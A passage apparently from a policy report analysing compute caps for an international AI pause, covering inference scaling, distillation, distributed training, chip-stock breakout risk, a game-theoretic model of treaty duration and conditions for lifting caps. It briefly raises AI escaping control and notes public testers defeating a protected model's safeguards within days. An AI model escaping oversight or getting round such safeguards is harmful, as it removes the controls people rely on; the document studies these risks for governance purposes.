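Another fix would count inference compute toward the threshold. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) propose that regulators work out how much inference compute a developer uses beyond the normal amount for its model, then convert the excess into training compute at rates close to those that Villalobos and Atkinson found. If the total passed the threshold, the model would be subject to the same duties as a larger one.

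Pistillo and Villalobos give the example of a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, for which they put normal inference at about 10^11 FLOP. The developer instead spends 10^15 FLOP on inference. Pistillo and Villalobos treat this as an excess of three orders of magnitude, equivalent to about two orders of magnitude of training compute, for a total of 10^26 FLOP. They conclude that the developer has crossed the EU's threshold.

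An increase from 10^11 to 10^15 is four orders of magnitude, not three. For most tasks the mistake doesn't change the answer, because they say the benefit levels off after two or three orders. For mathematics and coding, where they think the benefit continues, four orders would be worth about two and a half orders of training compute, giving a total nearer 3 × 10^26. Either total is well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. The American order, since revoked, covered only models above 10^26, so it would not have covered a model at exactly 10^26.

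A bigger problem is that Pistillo and Villalobos describe 10^11 FLOP as the normal amount for a request, when it is closer to the compute needed for a single token. A model with 90 billion parameters and 1.8 trillion training tokens takes about 10^24 FLOP to train and about 1.8 × 10^11 to process one token, so an ordinary 500-token answer would use several hundred times their figure. A regulator would need a better baseline, such as the compute used for a typical answer without extended reasoning, and different exchange rates between training and inference compute for different tasks.

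Even with good numbers, adding inference to the threshold would make a model's legal status depend on how someone used it. The same model could be below the threshold for a customer who asked short questions and above it for one who ran 10,000 attempts at a proof. Ord rejects the idea for this reason, because thresholds are meant to identify dangerous systems rather than dangerous uses. The developer of an open-weight model also wouldn't know how much inference anyone was using. Pistillo and Villalobos add that regulators would find the rule hard to apply to mathematics and coding. Heavy inference could lift models trained with as little as 10^22 or 10^23 FLOP over a legal threshold, and hundreds of such models exist.

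Counting heavy inference as training compute would be even more restrictive under MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP. If the excess inference counted as two orders of magnitude of training compute, any model trained with more than 10^22 FLOP would exceed the cap. Governments would in effect ban heavy inference for nearly every language model in common use.

### Rules for running models

In September 2026, *Beyond Training* compared the EU's AI Act, the revoked American order and the UK's voluntary code, and found that none of them attaches any duty to inference. The comparison leaves out the newer laws in California and New York, but their thresholds also count only training compute. The main exception among the pause proposals is Aguirre's limit on running speed, which is set at 10^20 FLOP per second and would stop only very large systems.

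*Beyond Training* also rates 20 ways to monitor or control inference, and finds that 15 rely on technology that commercial providers already use. This is encouraging for domestic law, since cloud companies could apply many of them to their customers. But the ratings show only that the basic technology exists, and no method was adequate against a capable state that ran the models itself. Anyone who fine-tunes a model can also remove its developer's built-in safeguards. These cases matter most for a treaty between rival states. Checking individual requests would also intrude on users' privacy much more than checking training runs does.

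### How far the advocates' replies go

MIRI's draft partly addresses the problem with a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on post-training. Ord's figures give a rough idea of what this would prevent. If reinforcement learning added about 1% to a pre-training run of around 10^25 FLOP, as he supposes for o1, then the reinforcement learning used about 10^23 FLOP, right at the limit. He supposes that o3 used ten times as much, which the limit would forbid. Grok 4's reinforcement learning, at about half of its total training compute, would be about 2,500 times the limit.

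The limit would therefore prevent anyone from repeating the largest reinforcement-learning runs, but developers could still train an ordinary model to reason. It would also be looser for smaller models. Reinforcement learning consists largely of running the model on problems, so a model with a third as many parameters could make about three times as many attempts with the same compute. The limit would not affect models that developers had taught to reason before the agreement began.

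The second reply, from Barnett, is that if dangerous abilities required a great deal of inference, people might be able to access them only on large clusters, which inspectors would already be monitoring under the agreement. This is a good answer to the threat of mass use, because a company that wanted to run thousands of automated researchers around the clock would need far more than 16 chips.

A limit on undeclared chips is less effective against inference scaling when it is used for only a few hard questions. For the 90-billion-parameter model above, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^14 FLOP. Using 10,000 times as much, as in Ord's example, takes 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP, which the 16 H100s that MIRI would leave undeclared could perform in about five and a half minutes at 35% of their peak speed. Generating text often uses chips less efficiently than training does, so it might take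 several times longer. The model would have to divide the work into parallel attempts, since a single chain of ten million tokens would take more than a day to write at 100 tokens a second. But a small hidden cluster could still answer dozens of questions a day.

Larger inference jobs could also run outside the largest monitored sites. Ord notes that inference is much easier than training to spread over many locations, because separate attempts at a problem don't need to exchange data constantly. Someone with a dozen small clusters could divide the attempts among them.

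MIRI's draft and the plan that Barnett describes would both let people keep running existing models with no limit on compute. Barnett justifies this on the grounds that those models are not catastrophically dangerous. That judgement applies to the models as people use them now, and new ways to organise long chains of reasoning or many attempts could change it without any new training run. MIRI would restrict research that makes AI more capable in general, but writing a better program for coordinating attempts involves no training run that an inspector could find. To keep the exemption safe, the technical body would have to keep testing old models with the best known inference methods, and governments would have to be willing to withdraw models they had promised to leave alone.

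If someone created a catastrophically dangerous model, Barnett thinks governments would also have to monitor inference and find every cluster able to run the model. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, which would fit in the memory of an undeclared 16-chip cluster. Barnett thinks control at that scale may be too difficult, and concludes that preventing the training would cost governments far less.

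## Distillation, model reuse and what the compute count includes

Governments that cap compute to prevent the training of dangerous models have to count the compute that goes into each model. The count becomes unclear when a developer builds on an existing model by using it to teach a new one, training it further, or enlarging it. These methods take less compute than training from scratch because the developer benefits from the operations that trained the existing model. The drafters of a cap have to decide whether those earlier operations count.

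### How distillation works

In distillation, one model, called the teacher, produces text that another model, the student, learns to imitate. The developer sends the teacher a large set of prompts, such as mathematics problems or requests for code, and saves the answers, along with the teacher's reasoning if it is shown. The developer may then discard answers that are wrong or badly written. Finally, it trains the student on the rest in the usual way, by making it predict each next token.

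A developer with access to the teacher's weights can also record the probability that the teacher gives to every possible next token. After the words "The capital of Australia is", a student trained on ordinary text sees only "Canberra". The teacher might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 8% and "banana" almost nothing, so the student also learns that Sydney is a more reasonable mistake than "banana". Because each token carries more information, the student needs fewer of them.

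The student's own training compute covers only this last stage. In early 2025, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere made a model called s1 by fine-tuning an existing Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters on 1,000 questions that a Google reasoning model had answered. They also made s1 reason for longer, and it solved 17 of the 30 problems on the AIME mathematics exam, compared with 8 for the Alibaba model. The fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100s, which is at most 2.5 × 10^19 FLOP, or a four-hundredth of the level at which MIRI would start monitoring. But the Alibaba model had taken about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Google has not published the figure for the teacher.

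### Measured gains and alleged copying

When DeepSeek released R1, it published scores for R1 and for six smaller models it had trained on about 800,000 examples written by R1. On the AIME mathematics exam, R1 scored 79.8% and the best of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6%. When DeepSeek instead applied reinforcement learning directly to the same 32-billion-parameter base model, without using R1's examples, it scored 47%. Distillation therefore brought the smaller model close to the score of a teacher that took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train. This result may overstate how well distillation works in general, because small models do much better on mathematics than on exams that test stored knowledge.

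Pistillo and Villalobos collected earlier measurements for distillation and for related techniques.

| Technique | Case | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| Distillation | Orca, a model with 13 billion parameters that learned from ChatGPT and GPT-4 | About 10 times less compute than ChatGPT |
| Distillation | MiniMA, which learned from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 | 50 times less compute |
| Distillation | Language models compared at equal performance | Up to 60% less compute |
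| Kickstarting | Agents that learned from specialist agents | 9.6 times fewer training steps |
| Reincarnation | Agents that reused an earlier agent's training | 10 to 15 times to match it, 2 to 5 times to surpass it |
| Model expansion | Larger models grown from small ones | 20% to 76% less compute |

Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that reusing a model can save up to about ten times the compute. For language models, that figure is based largely on how much smaller the student models were than their teachers, and smaller models are usually weaker. The comparison at equal performance gives a saving of 60%, or a factor of 2.5. The larger savings for kickstarting and reincarnation come from reinforcement-learning agents, not language models. A tenfold saving is therefore a cautious assumption for a regulator, but probably too high as an average.

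Developers have also accused rivals of distilling their models without permission. In January 2025, OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it did not publish that evidence. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US Congress that DeepSeek was still trying to copy American models. The same month, Anthropic said that DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

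These are claims by competitors, and neither company measured how much its rivals' models had improved as a result. If each exchange in Anthropic's count averaged 2,000 tokens, the total would be 32 billion, about 0.2% of what Meta used to pre-train Llama-3 8B. That is too little text to replace pre-training, but far more than the s1 team needed to teach a model to reason better.

Another difficulty is that any model trained on recent web text now learns a little from other companies' models, whether or not its developer intends it. In September 2025, DeepSeek said that it had not deliberately trained on OpenAI's outputs, but that the web pages in its training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models.

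### Fine-tuning, merging and enlargement

In three families of models that Pistillo and Villalobos examined, fine-tuning took less than 10% of the compute of the original training and raised scores considerably, especially on narrow tasks. They argue that fine-tuning rarely gives a model new general abilities, so regulators should count its compute only when it is large enough to amount to retraining.

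They put that line at 15% of the original training compute, using a scaling law from a 2022 DeepMind paper. In that law, loss falls in proportion to compute raised to the power 0.15. Random variation between runs is about 1% of the loss, so they look for a 2% improvement to be confident that it is real. The compute required is:

0.98^(−1/0.15) = 1.144

That is an increase of 14.4%, rounded up to 15%. If several rounds of fine-tuning together pass 15%, all of that compute would count. The exemption would spare regulators much work, since developers had posted more than 80,000 modified versions of Llama on the model-sharing site Hugging Face by the end of 2024.

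The rule barely affects the accuracy of the count, because leaving out fine-tuning below 15% can understate the total by no more than that. But it misses large gains in capability. The scaling law describes more pre-training on general text, whereas s1's fine-tuning used less than a hundred-thousandth of the base model's compute and more than doubled the model's score on one exam. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions, including a method that greatly improved a language model with 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training compute.

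Kickstarting and reincarnation are methods for training agents, which learn to act by trial and error. In kickstarting, trained agents demonstrate a task to a new one. The new agent also learns from its own attempts, so it can outperform its teachers. In one experiment, its final performance was 42% higher than that of an agent trained from scratch. Reincarnation uses what an earlier agent has learned to train its successor faster, so the developer doesn't have to start training again after changing the design.

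A developer can also combine existing models. In model merging, a search program joins parts of several models and keeps the combinations that work best. MIRI's definition of training covers any search that optimises a model's parameters, so it would include merging, but the search may take very little compute. Other combinations involve no training. Harned's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute* describes a system that passed answers between six open models and scored higher than GPT-4o on an automated test of answer quality. Each of the six had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and a rule based on training compute would not count the improvement from combining them.

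In model expansion, a developer copies a small trained model's parameters into part of a larger model, or derives the larger model's parameters from them, and then trains the whole model. The larger model learns faster because part of it is already trained. In one experiment, training the small model took 1% of the total compute, and the enlarged model reached the usual performance with about half the compute of a normal run. The largest saving in these studies, 76%, was for an image model. With the same method, a small GPT-type model needed 60% less compute and the language model BERT 39% less. Nobody in these studies enlarged a frontier model, so the savings at that scale are unknown.

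### What different rules count

A rule for adding up compute has to deal with at least four items besides the final run: the teacher model, any synthetic data (training text that a model wrote), failed runs, and earlier versions of the same model.

MIRI's draft counts the operations in each training run, so the compute used to train a teacher model does not add to the student's total. Neither does the compute used to generate synthetic data, because running a finished model does not optimise any parameters. The definition of a training run includes large searches for the best training settings if they update parameters, so an abandoned trial above 10^22 FLOP would need approval. The draft has no rule for adding that trial's compute to the final run's total. If a model that predates the agreement is trained further, only the new run counts.

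Miotti's 32-bit definition sets the unit of compute, not which activities count toward the total. If a conversion rule counted two 16-bit operations as one 32-bit operation, Miotti's total would be half of MIRI's for the same run.

The EU's AI Act applies its 10^25 threshold to the cumulative compute used for training, and its preamble lists pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning as examples. Pistillo and Villalobos complained in early 2025 that the Act did not deal with reused models. That July, the European Commission explained its interpretation in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

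According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), the compute total for a distilled model includes the FLOP used to create the original, as does the total for a quantised model, a copy that stores each parameter with fewer digits. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, compute generally counts if it contributes directly to updating the parameters, and this includes compute used to generate synthetic data. On that wording, a failed run that left nothing in the final model would not count.

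Before the guidelines appeared, Harned identified a loophole in the EU AI Act. The Act covers only models that companies place on the EU market, so a company could train a large teacher, never sell it in Europe, and sell a student there that was trained with less than 10^25 FLOP. Harned noted that the Commission could still classify the student as a systemic risk based on benchmarks. The guidelines narrow the loophole further by counting the teacher's compute, but only if the regulator knows that the teacher exists, and Ansari finds that governments have no independent way to check.

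Including the teacher model's compute also makes the count harder to calculate. The Commission chose compute as its measure partly because developers can estimate it fairly easily, but a developer who distils another company's closed model usually cannot know how much compute was used to train it.

The Commission uses a different test when another company later modifies a model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the company becomes responsible as a provider if its modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, a fixed threshold applies, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

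For gpt-oss-120B, which took about 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, the Commission's threshold for fine-tuning would be about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos would start counting fine-tuning compute at 7.5 × 10^23, and MIRI would forbid fine-tuning above 10^23. The Commission's threshold is the highest because a company that crosses it only becomes responsible for its own changes, whereas crossing MIRI's would be illegal.

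Pistillo and Villalobos suggest two ways to handle reuse in a reporting law. A regulator could apply the full duties to any student model whose teacher exceeded the threshold, or it could divide the threshold by the factor by which the technique reduces compute. The second option would lower the EU threshold from 10^25 to 10^24 for distilled models. For enlarged models, they suggest 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^24 to be cautious.

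Both suggestions become much harsher under a cap. Lowering MIRI's cap tenfold for distilled models would forbid training one with more than 10^23 FLOP. Forbidding every model distilled from a teacher above the cap could rule out almost any new model trained on web text, because such teachers generated some of that text. Governments would have to set a minimum share of training data that must come from a teacher before the rule applied, and nobody has worked out what that share should be.

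A regulator could in principle solve the problem by asking how much compute a developer would have needed to reach the same performance from scratch. An early draft of California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came close to this by covering any model reasonably expected to perform like one trained with 10^26 FLOP in 2024. The legislature dropped that wording. Applying it would have required a regulator to judge a model's capability, which advocates of compute caps want to avoid.

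### One model under two counts

Suppose an agreement caps training compute at 10^24 FLOP, and a company then plans a model with 30 billion parameters. An existing open-weight model with 100 billion parameters will generate half of the new model's 4 trillion training tokens. The table applies MIRI's definitions and then the Commission's counting method to this plan. All the figures are invented.

| Item | FLOP | MIRI's count | Commission's count |
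|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training the new model | 7.2 × 10^23 | Included | Included |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 6 × 10^22 | Included, with its own limit | Included |
| Writing 2 trillion tokens with the teacher | 4 × 10^23 | Left out | Included |
| Training the teacher, before the agreement | 5 × 10^24 | Left out | Included |
| Abandoned trial runs | 5 × 10^23 | Each judged separately | Apparently left out |
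| Total | | 7.8 × 10^23 | 6.2 × 10^24 |

The model is below the cap by MIRI's count and six times above it by the Commission's. Without the teacher's training, the Commission's count would still be 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, because generating the synthetic data alone takes enough compute to exceed the cap.

Under the EU rules, the company could go ahead and would stay below the 10^25 threshold. Under MIRI's draft, it would need approval from inspectors, who could read the synthetic data and refuse if the method of producing it was not on the approved list. MIRI therefore relies on inspection to control distillation. Inspection works for declared runs, but an operation as small as the s1 experiment would need no approval.

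### The stock of existing models

Many models that could serve as teachers already exist. In mid-2025, MIRI counted 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP. These would stay legal to run under its draft, and many have open weights. A developer could therefore use a teacher model that the cap would not let anyone train.

Distillation may be a limited threat to a compute cap, because it mostly spreads abilities that already exist. None of the six models that DeepSeek trained on R1's answers matched R1 on AIME. If a pause stopped developers from training stronger teacher models, distillation would make small models better and cheaper without making the best models much stronger. That would still matter for dangers such as cyberattacks, because more people could run a strong model on modest hardware.

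However, a teacher model can produce training data that is better than its ordinary answers. If it solves a certain kind of problem once in a hundred attempts, a developer can have it try hundreds of times, keep the correct solutions and train a student on them. The student may then solve such problems far more often than its teacher did. Suppose the 90-billion-parameter model from the discussion of inference makes 100 attempts at each of 100,000 problems, writing 5,000 tokens per attempt. That takes about 9 × 10^21 FLOP. Even if a rule counted the compute used to generate synthetic data, this work would use less than 1% of MIRI's cap. Like other uses of repeated attempts, the method works best where a computer can check the answers.

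Developers can also train existing models further, and MIRI's post-training limit is more effective against this. Under the scaling law that Pistillo and Villalobos use, adding 10^23 FLOP of general training to a model that took 4 × 10^24 would lower its loss by only about 0.4%. A broad improvement would require far more compute than the limit allows.

Governments cannot easily shrink the stock of published models because, as Barnett explains, nobody can prove that every copy of a model is gone. Every model that companies publish before an agreement adds to the stock permanently, so the later a pause begins, the more of what developers can use will fall outside the compute count for new models.

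### Training spread over many clusters

So far, the difficulty has been deciding which operations to count. When developers spread a run over many small clusters, inspectors may find the run harder to detect, but the total is just as clear, since a cap on training compute applies wherever the chips are.

Ordinary large training runs need very fast connections between groups of chips. Researchers have reduced this need by letting each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. In 2024, the start-up Prime Intellect used this approach to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens, with chips on three continents. The run used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, a sixteenth of MIRI's cap and roughly an eight-thousandth of Grok 4's total. Barnett notes that leading companies and smaller groups continue to publish better methods.

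Splitting a training run across small clusters doesn't reduce the number of operations it needs. On MIRI's assumptions, a cluster of 16 H100s performs about 5 × 10^23 FLOP a year. Matching Grok 4's training compute in a year would take 1,000 such clusters, with chips worth about $500 million, even if splitting the work wasted no compute. An operation of that size would involve many people and purchases. A run just above MIRI's cap would need only a few clusters, so splitting runs undermines a low cap much more than a high one.

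One response is to limit the memory of unmonitored clusters as well as their speed. Each site has to hold the model it is training and the extra records that training requires, so a memory limit restricts the model's size. MIRI's draft includes such a limit. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends memory and compute thresholds for clusters, together with chip tracking, whistleblowing and forensic accounting. Barnett suggests that if a memory limit were not enough, the maximum size of unmonitored clusters could be reduced, though this would require more intrusive checks. Internet providers could also look for suspicious patterns of data transfer, although he thinks a skilled adversary might evade detection, and intelligence agencies could search for such operations directly.

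MIRI would also ban research into better distributed training methods, but there are lawful reasons to pursue it. RAND's *Pooling Europe's compute* describes how distributed training could combine European clusters that are individually too small for frontier work. Power companies are also usually more willing to supply several smaller sites than one enormous one. Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents operating at the start of 2026. Pooled and running at 35% of peak speed, they would reach 10^24 FLOP in about six and a half hours. European governments that saw pooling as their way to compete with the United States would have to give up the research or do it under the supervision of a body that the United States and China control.

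## Growing chip stocks and when to raise the cap

Factories could keep making chips under a cap on training compute. MIRI's draft agreement allows production to continue wherever inspectors can track each new chip to a declared facility, and halts it only at plants that can't be monitored. Companies would keep buying chips to run existing models, so the world's stock would probably grow throughout a pause. The longer the pause lasted, the faster a country that broke the agreement could train a forbidden model. When governments lifted the cap, developers could suddenly use far more compute than anyone had used before.

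### Breakout

A party attempts a breakout when it tries to create a superintelligence before anyone else can stop it. How long it needs depends partly on how many chips it can switch over from permitted work. A government with 100,000 H100s running at 35% of peak speed would need about 167 days for a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of Grok 4's. If its stock doubled every six months, it would have 1.6 million H100s after two years and could finish in about ten days. If secret research had also cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, training an equally capable model would take little more than a day. A real attempt would take longer, because it would need data, tested code and a network joining all those chips, but other governments would still have to notice and respond before it finished.

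MIRI acknowledges the objection that its plan is too permissive because it allows chips to remain. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild them. MIRI would keep the chips so that people can still use existing models, and it is optimistic that strong verification and the political will to enforce the rules would stop a rogue state. It also expects that gathering chips in declared facilities would make them easier for governments to monitor and disable, which would discourage violations. This answer is weaker for the United States and China, because disabling a data centre in either country would mean attacking a nuclear power.

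### Compute overhang

A compute overhang is a stock of chips that could train much stronger models than the rules allow. If the stock doubled every six months during a five-year pause, it would grow about a thousandfold. A company that could have trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP when the pause began could use 5 × 10^29 soon after it ended, along with five years of algorithmic improvements.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), which models how fast a lab should develop AI, collects several versions of this worry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists a compute overhang as one way a pause can backfire. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI, warns that compute left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended.

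The same paper also argues against this worry. It separates the risk of having a powerful model, which adds up month by month, from the risk of training a stronger one, which adds up with each gain in capability. A lab that pauses early and resumes with more compute gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster, so it spends fewer months exposed at each. If the pause starts early enough, this reduces risk by more than the wait added. In the paper's example, the two effects cancel out for a pause starting at month 12.8, and a later pause raises the total risk.

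This result assumes that the danger per month from training stronger models is proportional to the speed of progress. Going twice as fast doubles the monthly danger but halves the number of months, so the total is unchanged. If the monthly danger rose with the square of the speed, going twice as fast would double the total. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) for the point that faster catch-up could add risk in that case. Nobody has measured which relationship holds.

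Evidence from past models is indirect. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) finds that general capabilities rarely jump suddenly. Its literature search found only a few dramatic gains, such as GPT-3's on a set of mathematics word problems, and the two it examines came with at least roughly tenfold increases in training compute. This is reassuring if governments raise a cap in small steps, but it provides little evidence about a thousandfold increase, which no developer has ever made at once.

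Governments could raise the cap from 10^24 to 5 × 10^26 FLOP in six increases of about threefold each. If they tested the new models for a year after each increase, the process would take six years. Threefold yearly progress in algorithms would make each threefold increase in compute equivalent to about a ninefold one. Until the last increase, the unused chips would remain available for a breakout.

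### A model of an agreement under growing compute

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses game theory to estimate how long two rivals could keep up a pause while their chip stocks grew. In the model, one country leads the other by six months. The follower advances through its own research and by learning from the leader's work, which is called diffusion. Diffusion provides 81% of the follower's progress at first but fades as the gap closes, so if the leader stops, the follower needs 12 months to catch up rather than six.

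Under the agreement, both countries stop research on stronger AI and continue safety research, but their compute still doubles every six months. Gan assumes that quadrupling compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. The gap between the countries stays the same, but a follower that starts cheating later has more chips and closes it sooner. Catching up takes 12 months if the cheating starts when the pause does, 8.6 months if it starts a year later and 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The leader has to detect the cheating and restart its programme within that time, which Gan calls the response window.

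Both governments pay for monitoring, which detects a secret programme at random, m times a month on average. In Gan's example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, a successful breakout at 3.2 and an open race at 1.0. A cheat who is caught in time ends up in the race. With a response window of w months, the chance of escaping detection is e^(−mw), so cheating doesn't pay if:

1.0 + 2.2 × e^(−mw) ≤ 2.5

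which means m × w ≥ ln(2.2/1.5) = 0.383

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring. But cooperation's payoff is only 1.5 higher than racing's, and monitoring reduces each country's payoff by 27 × m, so neither will accept m above 1.5/27, or 0.056. Monitoring can deter cheating and still be acceptable to both countries only while the window is at least 0.383/0.056, or about 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9. After that, enough monitoring to deter cheating would make cooperation worse than racing for each country.

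This standard of deterrence is very weak for a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence. At the minimum level of monitoring, a country that cheated would still succeed 68% of the time, and it complies only because it expects to do no better by cheating. Holding the success rate to 10% at the start of the pause would require m of about 0.19, more than three times the level either country would accept.

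In Gan's model, the agreement lasts 18.9 months, and either of two changes extends it. If both countries commit to the same safety research and can verify it, cooperation becomes safer and more valuable, and the agreement lasts to month 25.5. If instead monitoring costs half as much, it lasts to month 31.8. Making both changes would not extend it further, because by month 31.8 too little of the planned 36-month pause remains for a breakout to succeed before the scheduled restart.

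The table shows how the date moves when Gan changes the example.

| Change to the main example | Last month at which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Verified, matched safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Follower has the leader's compute and learns nothing from it | Never possible |
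| Leader's secret programme also gets faster as compute grows | 12.4 |
| Rapid AI progress without a pause would take 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

Gan chose the values of cooperation, cheating and racing as illustrations and says there is no evidence to guide some of these choices. For the game, Gan also assumes that a breakout succeeds if the follower overtakes the paused leader, although in the underlying simulation the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final level of capability first. The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last.

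The results also change if the game uses the much higher risks in Gan's underlying scenario, where racing from the start gives an 80% chance of catastrophe. Racing is then so dangerous that the leader would stay paused even if its rival cheated, so its threat to restart isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after six months of safety research, and cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4.

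In every variation with a response window, the window shrinks because compute keeps growing. It would not shrink if governments froze the chip stock. This supports pairing a cap with limits on chip production, such as the quotas that Al Ramiah and colleagues propose. However, scarcer chips would make permitted models more expensive to run. Gan doesn't model whether companies would buy fewer chips during a pause.

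In the simulation, a two-year pause by both countries cuts the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 7%, even though both restart with much more compute, because safety research done during the pause makes every later stage less dangerous. The 7% figure assumes that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other. If the second country's programme runs to completion, the chance after the same pause is 79%. The simulation also assumes that danger is proportional to speed, which people worried about an overhang dispute.

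### How earlier treaties ended

A compute cap gives governments a simple way to end a pause, since they can raise the limit in stages until it no longer restricts anyone. Most proposals give little detail on how to decide when each increase is safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, by Lennart Finke of ETH Zürich, compares the possible rules for making that decision.

Finke first looked at earlier treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships and the environment. None of them defined a test for whether its purpose had been achieved. They mainly set their own duration and the terms on which a country could leave. START ran for 15 years with the option of a five-year extension, and either party could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. The United States used a similar clause in 2002 to leave the Anti-Ballistic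 Missile Treaty, which had no end date. Such clauses can also cause disputes. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many other members still do not recognise that withdrawal.

The ozone treaties provide a different model. States committed themselves to research in the Vienna Convention of 1985 and agreed on restrictions two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Finke would reverse the order for AI by imposing restrictions immediately and deciding later on the conditions for relaxing them.

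### Conditions for raising the cap

Finke judges possible conditions by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, which means that a condition is met only when the dangers have been dealt with, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents try to block it. The second is preservation of sovereignty, or how much freedom states keep to leave if their view of AI changes. The third is verifiability, which means that there is no doubt about whether the condition has been met, and the fourth is whether similar conditions have worked in earlier treaties. This ranking assumes that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s but also expect large economic gains from it.

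| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None written into the treaty | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| A record free of serious AI incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| Countries set up a joint, worldwide AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
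| Progress in preparedness, including expert consensus | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Conditions that a new organisation specifies later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

A fixed time limit is easy to verify, but companies that expected the treaty to lapse could spend its last years preparing for a rush, which would add to the overhang. The medium rating for the accuracy of an incident-free record as a condition seems generous, because Finke concedes that harmless use of today's models doesn't show that stronger ones would be safe, and that someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause incidents on purpose. If the condition were a global AI project, any country whose membership was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

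Expert consensus is the most direct condition for raising the cap, but the experts need a precise question. A council could estimate the chance that unrestricted development would cause a catastrophe over the next 25 years, but governments might reject the estimate if, for example, they worried more than the council did about unemployment and less about AI escaping control. The council could instead judge whether researchers had solved particular technical problems, such as proving mathematically that a system cannot produce harmful output.

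Practical tests would be easier to pass but less conclusive. Finke cites an experiment in which testers spent 3,000 hours trying to get harmful answers from a protected model, and none found a method that worked on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A treaty that relied on the first result would have raised its cap too soon.

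### Who has to agree

Finke recommends an initial five-year period, during which governments would set up an organisation to propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. The parties would have to accept those conditions. If they couldn't agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country that wanted development to resume could therefore make the cap lapse by refusing both the conditions and the extension.

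Deadlock has the opposite effect under MIRI's draft. The cap stays, because the United States and China must both approve any lasting change. MIRI's suggested conditions are also more demanding, and include a field of alignment research (work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) that has been solving problems for years and a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence. MIRI would also want strong controls on misuse and a cautious AI project under global monitoring. Leaders could add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power. MIRI thinks a five-year pause might reduce risk substantially but might not be enough, and it prepares for one that could last decades. Either length is much longer than cooperation lasts in any of Gan's examples.

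Miotti's draft has the simplest rule. An international agency may lift the cap if it acquires "compelling evidence" that it can safely build and deploy human-level AI and superintelligence. This rule directly addresses the danger the treaty is about, but the draft doesn't say what would count as compelling. The agency would also judge its own work, since the draft makes it responsible for research on highly powerful systems.

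Miotti would let a country withdraw after extraordinary events with six months' notice. Finke recommends four months, because a longer wait might let a country outside the agreement overtake its members. This figure is based on a scenario in which an outsider has acquired enough chips to train at the limit and is starting to build a data centre for them. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members who gave notice immediately could resume before the outsider was ready. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outside country could realistically develop frontier AI.

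This reasoning applies to a cap near the frontier, where reaching the limit takes a very large data centre, but not to a cap of 10^24 FLOP. 1,000 H100s can reach that lower cap in about a month, and many countries outside the agreement could already own that many chips. The notice period also has to give the remaining members time to react to a country that is leaving, and four months' warning would become less useful each year as the chip stock grew.

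A low cap also limits the evidence that could justify raising it. Researchers could test safety methods on old models and on new ones below the limit, but not on the stronger models that a higher cap would allow. Raising the cap in small steps would provide some of that evidence, since researchers could test whether the methods still worked on each new group of models. If the methods failed, governments could lower the cap again, but copies of the newly trained models might remain.

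## Other ways to define what a pause forbids

Training compute is only a proxy for the danger that governments want to prevent, which makes a cap hard to set, lower and lift. Governments could instead base the rule on something closer to the danger, such as superintelligence itself or a model's test results, or on something easier to observe, such as a company's size or the number of chips it owns.

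### Banning superintelligence by name

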